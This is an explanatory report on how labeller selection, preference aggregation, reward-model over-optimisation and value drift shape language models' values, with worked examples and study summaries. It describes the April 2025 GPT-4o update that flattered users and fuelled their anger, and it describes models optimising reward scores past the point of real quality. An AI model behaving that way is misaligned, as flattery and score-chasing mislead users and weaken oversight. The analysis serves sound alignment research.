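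Kirk and colleagues used PRISM for three case studies. In one, they sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and found that people's backgrounds partly predicted which topics they raised, although people of many backgrounds raised every topic. In the other two, they examined whether different people prefer different models, and how the choice of whom to ask affects the welfare of the population a model serves. Comparing groups in PRISM takes some care because people wrote their own prompts. A group that gives a model low scores may dislike its style, or may have asked it harder questions.

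In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by drawing every item from one pool of 1,761 prompts and responses related to gender. Each of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated five items for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The statistical model behind these figures estimates odds, so the percentages are probably differences in odds, not in points on the scale. On that reading, if a woman had a 50% chance of rating a response above a certain level of toxicity, a man's chance would be about 45%.

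People within each group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups. An individual label could easily change if a different woman gave it, even though replacing men with women would shift the average rating only slightly.

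*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at Meta, reports the largest survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each prompt. One response was a Llama model's default reply. The researchers chose the other three so that two sat at opposite ends of a range of values and one was balanced.

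Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial number of people fell towards each combination of extremes. A developer that recruited by nationality alone would miss much of this variation.

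Some of the spread in people's averages would appear even if everyone chose at random. If the prompts were evenly divided, each person made about seven choices per dimension. With the three selected responses scored 0, 0.5 and 1, random choices would produce averages with a standard deviation of about 0.15 around 0.5. The survey is good evidence that people choose differently, but the spread alone doesn't show how much of that difference is stable preference.

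### Responses that are too alike

Ordinary labelling projects don't select responses for contrast. To find out what models write by default, Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had an AI judge place each response on two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. In English, all 21 models were almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41% of people's scores fell. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

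Labellers usually choose from at most four responses. When a model wrote four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that leaned towards survival values. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably raise these shares.

One of the paper's examples is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four responses are secular, a religious labeller can only pick the kindest or the clearest, and the recorded choice will look like a secular labeller's.

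Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters for training. They took the prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge compare the responses, always choosing the one closer to a single value, such as traditionalism. The judge stood in for a group of labellers who all agreed and cared only about that value. The researchers used its choices to train two Llama models, then checked how often the trained versions expressed the value more strongly than the originals. When trained on PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 models, they did so only about half the time, close to chance. Training on new responses from a single Llama model worked no better.

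The remedy is to have the model write the alternatives together, so that a response of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling. They asked one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither. When they repeated the training with these responses, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

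The same AI judge chose the labels and graded the results. On hand-labelled tests, it was right 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. Since it judged every set of responses, its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference between them. The finding suggests that recruiting different labellers isn't enough to change a model. If labellers who agree completely can't teach a model a value from ordinary responses, a mixed group is unlikely to do so.

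Making responses differ on purpose has drawbacks. A language model determines what counts as diverse, so it may write a stereotyped religious answer that religious people would not choose. Labellers also spend more effort on differences in values, and perhaps less on the small differences in accuracy or clarity between a model's usual responses.

The researchers then used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. Its labellers were 3,603 people from the same five countries as the 15,000 survey participants, but not the same people. A labelling platform hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Zhang and colleagues announced almost 200,000 comparisons in July 2025, and the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has 233,319. About two thirds are in languages other than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so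 other researchers can see how opinion divided on each one, which isn't possible with only one labeller per prompt.

### How aggregation can hide a majority

Even when labellers can express their preferences, the reward model has to combine them into one set of scores. Suppose there are three possible answers to the user who is looking for another job. Answer A weighs both sides, B advises saying nothing until they have a signed offer, and C advises telling the boss today. Sixty per cent of labellers like a balanced discussion and think C is reckless, so they rank A first, B second and C last. The other 40 per cent want a plain recommendation, so they rank B first, C second and A last.

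| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60 to 40 |
| A against C | A wins 60 to 40 |
| B against C | B wins 100 to 0 |

A beats each rival and is the first choice of most labellers. But if labellers compare all three pairs equally often, A's win rates add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's to 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C's to 0.4. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these labels puts B first, about 0.31 points above A. The reward model then predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of labellers chose A over B. If the language model starts out giving each answer equally often and β is 0.1, training makes it give B about 95% of the time, by the same arithmetic that turned 60% into 98%.

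*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the rule behind this result, that fitted scores rank responses by their Borda score, also called the Borda count. The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each response's predicted wins against all the others add up to the wins that labellers recorded for it. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as their total win rates. The theorem assumes, among other things, that every pair of responses is equally likely to come up.

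The choice of which pairs to compare can change the result. If the developer never asks anyone to compare B with C, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first, while B and C tie even though every labeller prefers B to C. In this example, A comes first whenever labellers compare B with C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked all the responses to a prompt, which produces every pair once. A project that shows two responses at a time may leave some pairs out, and could reach the opposite result with the same labellers and opinions.

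The example also shows how a large change in the labellers can leave the winner unchanged. If p is the share who rank A first, A's total is 2p and B's is 2 − p, so A leads only when p is above two thirds. If the developer recruits new labellers and p rises from 45% to 65%, B still wins, though by a smaller margin, and A moves ahead only if p rises further, for example to 70%. If the developer instead takes the majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, A wins whenever p is above one half.

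Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the labeller is. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer answers about topics other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. The labels record how many people preferred each response, but not how much the choice mattered to them.

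They also show that labellers can have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls from 1.4 to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A wins with 1.2. Labellers working separately are unlikely to try this, but an organised group could.

### Other ways to combine preferences

A developer that knows each labeller's group can use a different rule. Here is what five rules do with the three answers.

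| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit all the labels, with every pair equally common | B first |
| Take the majority vote on each pair, then fit | A first |
| Give the two groups equal weight, then fit | B first, by a wider margin (1.5 to 1.0) |
| Choose the single answer that is best for the worst-off group | B |
| Match the share of people who prefer each answer | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

*Group weights* let a developer correct for a group that is too small among its labellers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of ways to represent disagreement, write a population's answers as a weighted average:

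P(answer) = w₁ · P(answer in group 1) + w₂ · P(answer in group 2) + …

The weights are the groups' shares of the population. A developer can also choose other weights.

Weighting makes the results less precise. If 50 of 1,000 labellers belong to a minority and the developer gives them half the total weight, each of them counts 19 times as much as each of the other labellers. By the usual survey formula, the whole sample is then only as precise as one of about 190 equally weighted people. The simple average also works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group, but people belong to several. Someone also has to make the political choice of which groups count.

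*Worst-off-group methods* select the answer that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, is a well-known example. In the job example, suppose each group gets 2 points for its first choice, 1 for its second and 0 for its last. A leaves the smaller group with 0 and C leaves the larger group with 0. B wins because it gives every group at least 1 point.

This protects minorities from the Pell Grant problem, but it ignores group size. A group of 1% has the same claim as a group of 40%, so whoever defines the groups has a lot of power. The method also has to assume that a point of satisfaction means the same in every group, which comparisons between two responses can't establish.

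*Distributional methods* try to keep the disagreement. One kind trains the model to give each answer as often as people would. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested this on a small Llama model (one billion parameters) with multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. Open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud* were harder, and a model trained on them lost some of its creative ability. This is a workshop paper about one model, and larger models may behave differently.

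Matching the share of people who choose each answer suits a model that simulates a survey. It is odd for an assistant, because a user who asks about the boss once gets A or B at random, regardless of which would suit them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a perfect overall match can hide large errors. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but the model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

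Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. For answer A, the range would show that some people rate it highly and others poorly. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. Marking down responses with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But a developer that used this method on contested questions would tend to favour bland answers, and would still have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

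### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues tested whether differences between groups of raters affect the finished model. They used DPO to train separate versions of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different people's ratings. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

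The choice of group made a difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between White and Black participants' models was 0.046. The researchers describe these as differences of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. They found no significant effect on the quality a model was not trained for. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change emotional awareness.

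The direction of the second and third results looks strange, because conservatives and Black participants had rated the responses as *more* emotionally aware. A likely explanation is that people who are easily satisfied teach a model less about what to improve. GPT-4o-mini also judged every model by one standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' ideas than to others'. The experiment shows that the models differ, but not that one group's model is better.

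The statistical tests show that the differences were consistent across the seven models. But all seven learned from the same people, so the tests are much weaker evidence that a new sample of conservatives or liberals would produce the same gap. Training more models on randomly chosen groups of the same size would show how much difference to expect by chance.

Ali and colleagues also varied the procedure, which lets one compare the choice of labellers with more technical decisions.

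| Change | Effect on the toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 lower |
| A five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | 0.044 lower |
| All ratings instead of the majority vote | 0.084 lower |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm | 0.139 lower |

Training on everyone's five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. In this study, the gender of the labellers mattered, but less than any of the technical choices. A developer that recruited labellers carefully and then took the majority vote could lose more through the vote than it gained through recruitment, at least on this measure.

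The researchers conclude from the third row that disagreement contains useful information, which a majority vote throws away. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that using everybody's ratings helps whether or not the disagreement is kept. Averaging the ratings for each item also removes the disagreement, yet it lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. Using one person's rating per item lowered it by only 0.146. Training only on items where everyone agreed lowered it least, by 0.039, but that model had very little data because people disagreed about some 85% of the items.

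### Where a model's values come from

Other research suggests that preference labels have little influence on a model's values because earlier training stages have already set them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions from PRISM on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

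Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning (the imitation stage), and it came early. When a small Llama model imitated WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within about the first tenth of the training. When the same model imitated Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, the supportive share rose by 15 points instead. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but training on the datasets also changed the model's stances.

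The researchers then trained the models on two popular preference datasets and report minimal or no changes. That description is fair for abortion, where no share moved by more than 13 points in the figures they give for one of the datasets, but less fair for climate change, where one training method raised support by 27 points.

Bhatia and colleagues trace the small effects to the data. The chosen and rejected responses in these datasets differed mostly in style and rarely in the position they took. Zhang and colleagues had found the same problem in model-written responses. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled the same side as preferred throughout.

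With this contrast, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when supporting responses were preferred. When opposing responses were preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. A simplified relative of DPO raised support by 15 points. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, hardly moved the model in either direction, probably because of the penalty for departing from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. These PPO runs evidently stopped far short of the ideal solution on which the 98% figure is based.

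These results fit with Ali and colleagues' better than they first appear to. Ali and colleagues used responses from a model without safety training, so the responses probably varied a lot in toxicity, and toxicity is what changed. Preference labels seem able to change a model in whatever ways the responses differ, and the responses in an ordinary dataset differ little in the values they express.

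*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The team took pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released versions. The fine-tuned and released versions scored very similarly on tests of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating at a programming task. The team had not expected this result and warns against applying it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

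The comparison covers safety behaviour, and political or cultural values may not follow the same pattern. It also doesn't rule out indirect influence from labellers. Supervised fine-tuning data can include text by earlier models, and if those models learned from preference labels, some of that influence could carry over. Supervised fine-tuning may also be hard to control. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, by the same team, reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the data often works surprisingly poorly.

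Pre-training also influences models, including reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built from Llama and others from Google's Gemma, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Those built from Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models already showed the same difference before being turned into reward models.

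To see whether labels could remove the tilt, the researchers trained pairs of reward models, one from Llama and one from Gemma, on identical preference data. On a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training but then remained. On another dataset, the gap had largely closed after about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. A published pair of reward models also still differed after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their design deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

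The finding matters for labellers, even though one-word answers are very different from what assistants produce and the differences between model families were of medium size. In the formula for the ideal trained model, the starting probabilities come from earlier training. The scores are supposed to represent the labellers, but they partly depend on the model the developer built the reward model from. A small labelling project would therefore find it hard to tell how much of its reward model's values came from its labellers.

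Community Alignment makes a fuller test possible because it has contrasting responses and many labellers for the same prompts. Researchers could train some models on labels from one country, others on labels from another, and several more on random mixtures of the same size. If the national models differed from each other more than the random ones did, the choice of labellers would explain the extra difference. Repeating the test with two base models would show whether changing the labellers has a larger effect than changing the base model.

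## How a reward model drifts from people's values

A trained reward model keeps giving the same response the same score, but the responses it has to score can change, and so can people's views. Value drift is a growing gap between what the model scores highly and what the people it represents would now endorse.

A reward model can have labeller bias, or values inherited from pre-training, from the first day. If it picks the same response as people 65% of the time at launch and 65% a year later, it may be a poor reward model, but it hasn't drifted. One that falls from 72% to 65% has drifted. The two now perform equally badly, but new labels from the same source might restore the second and would do little for the first.

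The gap between a reward model and people's values can grow because the labelling operation changes, training pushes the language model towards responses unfamiliar to the reward model, public norms change, or the language model's answers change what people prefer. Researchers have measured the effect of unfamiliar responses many times, but there is much less direct evidence for the other causes.

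### When the labelling operation changes

A developer that keeps buying labels pools the work of different people, so the model's answers can change even if no labeler changes their mind. In the job question, when 60% of the labels favored answer A, the ideal trained model gave A 98% of the time. If the developer then switches to a supplier whose staff choose A 40% of the time and buys the same number of labels, the pooled share falls to 50%, the score gap disappears, and the model gives A half the time. If the developer also discards the old labels, the model gives A only 2% of the time.

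New instructions could have the same effect even if the staff doesn't change. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers different priorities for the final evaluations than for training. A developer that changed priorities halfway through collecting its training labels would be fitting one reward model to two different tasks.

There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract in which the developer and supplier spend the first weeks settling goals and methods, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of later ones. Labels from the first and last weeks may therefore reflect different understandings of the task. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat model, reports that different labelling platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, but this refers to answers people wrote for the model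 to imitate, not preference labels. No developer appears to have published a comparison of reward models before and after a change of staff.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented change to a reward signal involved users' clicks and came with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

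OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how memory worked and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

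A small change in the weights can be enough to make the reward favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users' clicks scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If clicks make up 30% of the reward, the candid answer scores higher by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, this change reduces the share of candid answers from 73% to 12%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

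OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good. In A/B tests, which try a new version on a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. But those tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. They measured much the same short-term approval that the new signal rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong thing. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

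Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

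This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which called it an early assessment. OpenAI withdrew the whole update, so the reversal doesn't show how much of the problem the clicks caused. But the gap between the reward and users' values opened because OpenAI changed what it rewarded, since those values can hardly have changed over a weekend.

### Training towards unfamiliar responses

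Training a language model for high scores can lead it to produce responses very different from those the labellers saw. The answers improve at first, but past some point people's opinion of them falls while the scores keep rising. This is called over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The classic measurements of this drift come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised a language model to score well with these smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

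They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

and for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score,

gold score = d(α − βd)

α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation then makes them worse. (This β is different from the one that sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

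| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a worse result here than choosing the best of ten. The general shape of this relationship is well supported, because Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted their results for up to 60,000.

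Part of the loss comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus random error, the top-scoring response will owe part of its score to luck. But under the researchers' assumptions, noise alone would slow the improvement without making the answers worse. They attribute the decline mainly to unfamiliar responses. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length may keep giving longer responses higher scores long after the extra words have stopped helping.

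More labels reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model only worked like stopping training early, and did not improve answers at any given distance from that model. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) also supports the explanation. It found that reward models lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, and more on unfamiliar responses. The problem also occurs in methods that skip the separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.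 Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

How far a developer can safely go depends on how many labels it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which response quality follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the spread in quality between responses, and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and the labels give no information about other responses. The best of a larger pool is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one, which is why the logarithm appears. Collecting ten times as many labels raises the useful limit on K by only about 2.3. If the gain is proportional to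 √ln M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by about 40%.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For the smallest reward model they trained, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in ln M explained nearly as much, 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root.

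None of the gold-model experiments used human preferences to measure success. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves leave out a further gap between the labels people give and what they want. A labeller who believes a false citation would contribute to that gap.

### Why developers label in rounds

The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the current model's responses, retrain the reward model, train the language model a bit further and repeat. Meta did this for Llama 2, an early and unusually well-documented case. Labellers wrote prompts and compared responses from two versions of the model, and Meta received their labels in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, Meta collected labels on the latest version's responses, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses unlike those it was trained on. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons and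 trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests why this helps. Suppose the model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The last term is the benefit of working in rounds. A second round adds 0.69βd, but a fifth adds only 0.22βd. Adding rounds does not reduce the noise that the researchers associate with α.

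Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used small models, and a larger reward model supplied the preference labels. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never quite disappeared, and for most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was the safest choice, because models carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

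When Meta trained RLHF-V3 only on responses from the previous version, the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta says it fixed the problem by adding the best responses from all earlier versions.

Wolf and colleagues' simulated labeller never changed its preferences, so its old labels stayed correct, but real people's labels can go out of date. A developer that keeps all of them guards against over-optimisation but gives more weight to what people used to think. The labelling operation can also change with each new round.

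### When norms change but the labels don't

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B when a developer collects its labels, but only 45% do a few years later, perhaps because employers have become quicker to punish disloyalty. A model trained on the old labels still gives A 98% of the time, although most people now prefer B.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, describes both RLHF and DPO as training on a snapshot of preferences that does not update automatically after release. The paper explores what could follow by simulating 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, and another point represents the values that best suit current social conditions. That second point moves, sometimes gradually and sometimes in sudden jumps.

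At each step, people move towards the values that suit current conditions, towards their neighbours' values and slightly at random. They also move towards their assistant's record of their values, which is always somewhat out of date:

new record = (1 − λ) × old record + λ × the person's current values

If conditions change at a steady speed v, a person ends up behind them by

lag = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

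where w is how strongly people learn from conditions, α is now the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly its record updates. With the researchers' standard values (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without an assistant. Raising α to 0.5 makes it 0.24. Raising λ to 0.5 instead brings it down to 0.048, because a record that keeps up with the person does little to hold them back.

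In the simulations, people also took longer to recover from a sudden jump when the assistant's pull was stronger. They kept using the assistant because it still matched their values, even though both had fallen behind. The researchers call this a trust trap. They suggest weakening the pull when a person has fallen behind, but note that a real system could only estimate this indirectly.

These results follow more from the model's assumptions than from observations of real users. In the model, assistants pull people towards their past values and success means keeping up with current conditions, so any pull does harm when conditions change. "Alignment strength" in the equations is influence over the user, but a real assistant could follow someone's values closely without changing them. The useful result is that the delay depends on α/λ, so frequent updating can compensate for a good deal of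 influence.

The study also concerns assistants that each keep learning from one person, whereas a finished reward model scores responses the same way for everybody. Such a model is closer to the paper's extension in which developers add the same fixed values to every assistant. Those values constantly pull everyone towards the same point, and differences between groups shrink. To find out whether a real reward model has become out of date with people's values, researchers would need comparable people to label the same pairs of responses years apart. No such study of a commercial assistant appears to exist.

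### When the model changes what people prefer

AI models can change people's opinions, and Tomašev and colleagues cite three studies as evidence. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade. Costello and colleagues (2024) reported that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

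This could change a reward model only if ordinary use, in which the model is not set up to persuade, also changed people's views. Those people would then have to start preferring different responses, and their new preferences would have to reach the labels, either because they work as labellers or because the developer trains on users' clicks. These steps are plausible, but the three experiments did not test them.

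The loop would also be hard to detect, because if people come to like what an assistant gives them, they will agree with the reward model more often, and an ordinary check would show an improvement. Whether this counts as value drift depends on whether people would endorse the change if they knew how it came about. Someone who gave up a conspiracy theory after seeing good evidence probably would, but someone who has become used to constant praise might not. A developer could look for the effect by randomly assigning some people to go without the assistant for some months and comparing them with similar people who use it regularly.

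### A monitoring example

A developer could check for drift by having new people label a fixed set of pairs from time to time. Suppose that at launch a sample of people label 400 pairs, and the reward model agrees with them on 288 (72%). A year later, a fresh sample labels the same pairs, and the same reward model agrees with them on 260 (65%). If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

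√(0.72 × 0.28/400 + 0.65 × 0.35/400) ≈ 0.033

The drop of 0.07 is about 2.1 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain: the 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 13.4 percentage points.

The calculation doesn't account for both samples judging the same pairs. If agreement turned into disagreement on 50 pairs and disagreement into agreement on 22, the drop would be 3.3 standard errors instead of 2.1. It also assumes that the labels are independent. If 20 people labelled 20 pairs each, with a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same person, the 2.1 standard errors would shrink to about 1.5.

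A real drop would show that the reward model predicts the second sample's choices less well than the first's. Over-optimisation couldn't explain the drop, because the responses haven't changed. Detecting over-optimisation requires labels on what the language model writes now, so this check can't do it.

The drop could happen without any change in norms. Labelers in the second sample might be younger, come from other countries, have read different instructions or have worked less carefully. If 32% of the new labels were random guesses and the rest followed the old pattern, agreement would be 0.68 × 72% + 0.32 × 50%, or about 65%.

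Asking the original labellers again would help to separate these explanations.

| Original labellers, a year later | Fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 65% | The new sample differs from the old one |
| 65% | 65% | People have changed their minds |
| 65% | 72% | Something has changed within the original group, such as its interest in the task |

The developer could also mix in pairs where one response is plainly correct. If agreement falls on those as well, carelessness is a better explanation than new norms. Neither method is perfect, since some of the original labellers will have dropped out and the rest may be unusually keen. Detecting smaller changes also takes a much larger set, with about 1,850 pairs needed for a fall from 72% to 69% to reach two standard errors.

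### Should a model follow every change of opinion?

Even if the public has changed its mind, the developer may have good reason not to retrain. Opinions shift after a scandal or a news story and then shift back. They can also change for the worse. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that anchoring to past values might protect people when the change is harmful. On questions of fact, opinion is the wrong standard. If a false claim about a medicine becomes popular, a good reward model's scores should match public opinion less often than before.

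Averaging over time reduces the effect of brief swings. If each round of labels counts for 10% of the target and the previous target for 90%, a swing of 10 percentage points that lasts one round moves the target by 1 point. If the shift is permanent, the target moves about 65% of the way after ten rounds. But it follows a lasting change for the worse just as closely as one for the better.

Keeping old labels is a poor way to keep a model's values stable. Old labels may preserve respect for minority rights, but they also preserve a preference for long answers and the original labellers' views of what was offensive that year. A developer can instead decide which principles should be hard to change, write them down, and require a deliberate decision to alter them, while letting labels on tone or vocabulary follow current usage.

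## How outside groups have taken part so far

People outside an AI developer can supply both the principles it plans to keep and the labels it expects to replace. They have labelled responses, written criteria for judging the responses to a particular prompt, and proposed general principles. For the user who is looking for another job, the contributions might look like this.

| Contribution | Example | What it applies to |
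|---|---|---|
| Label | Response A is better than response B | One pair, plus whatever the reward model generalises from it |
| Criterion | The response should ask whether the boss has punished people for leaving | Every response to this prompt |
| Principle | The assistant should help people reach their own decisions | Every prompt where somebody has a decision to make |

A reward model needs thousands of labels, though each can take less than a minute to give. A group could agree on a principle in an afternoon, but another person or, often, a model then has to interpret it for each prompt.

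### Volunteers who wrote and ranked answers

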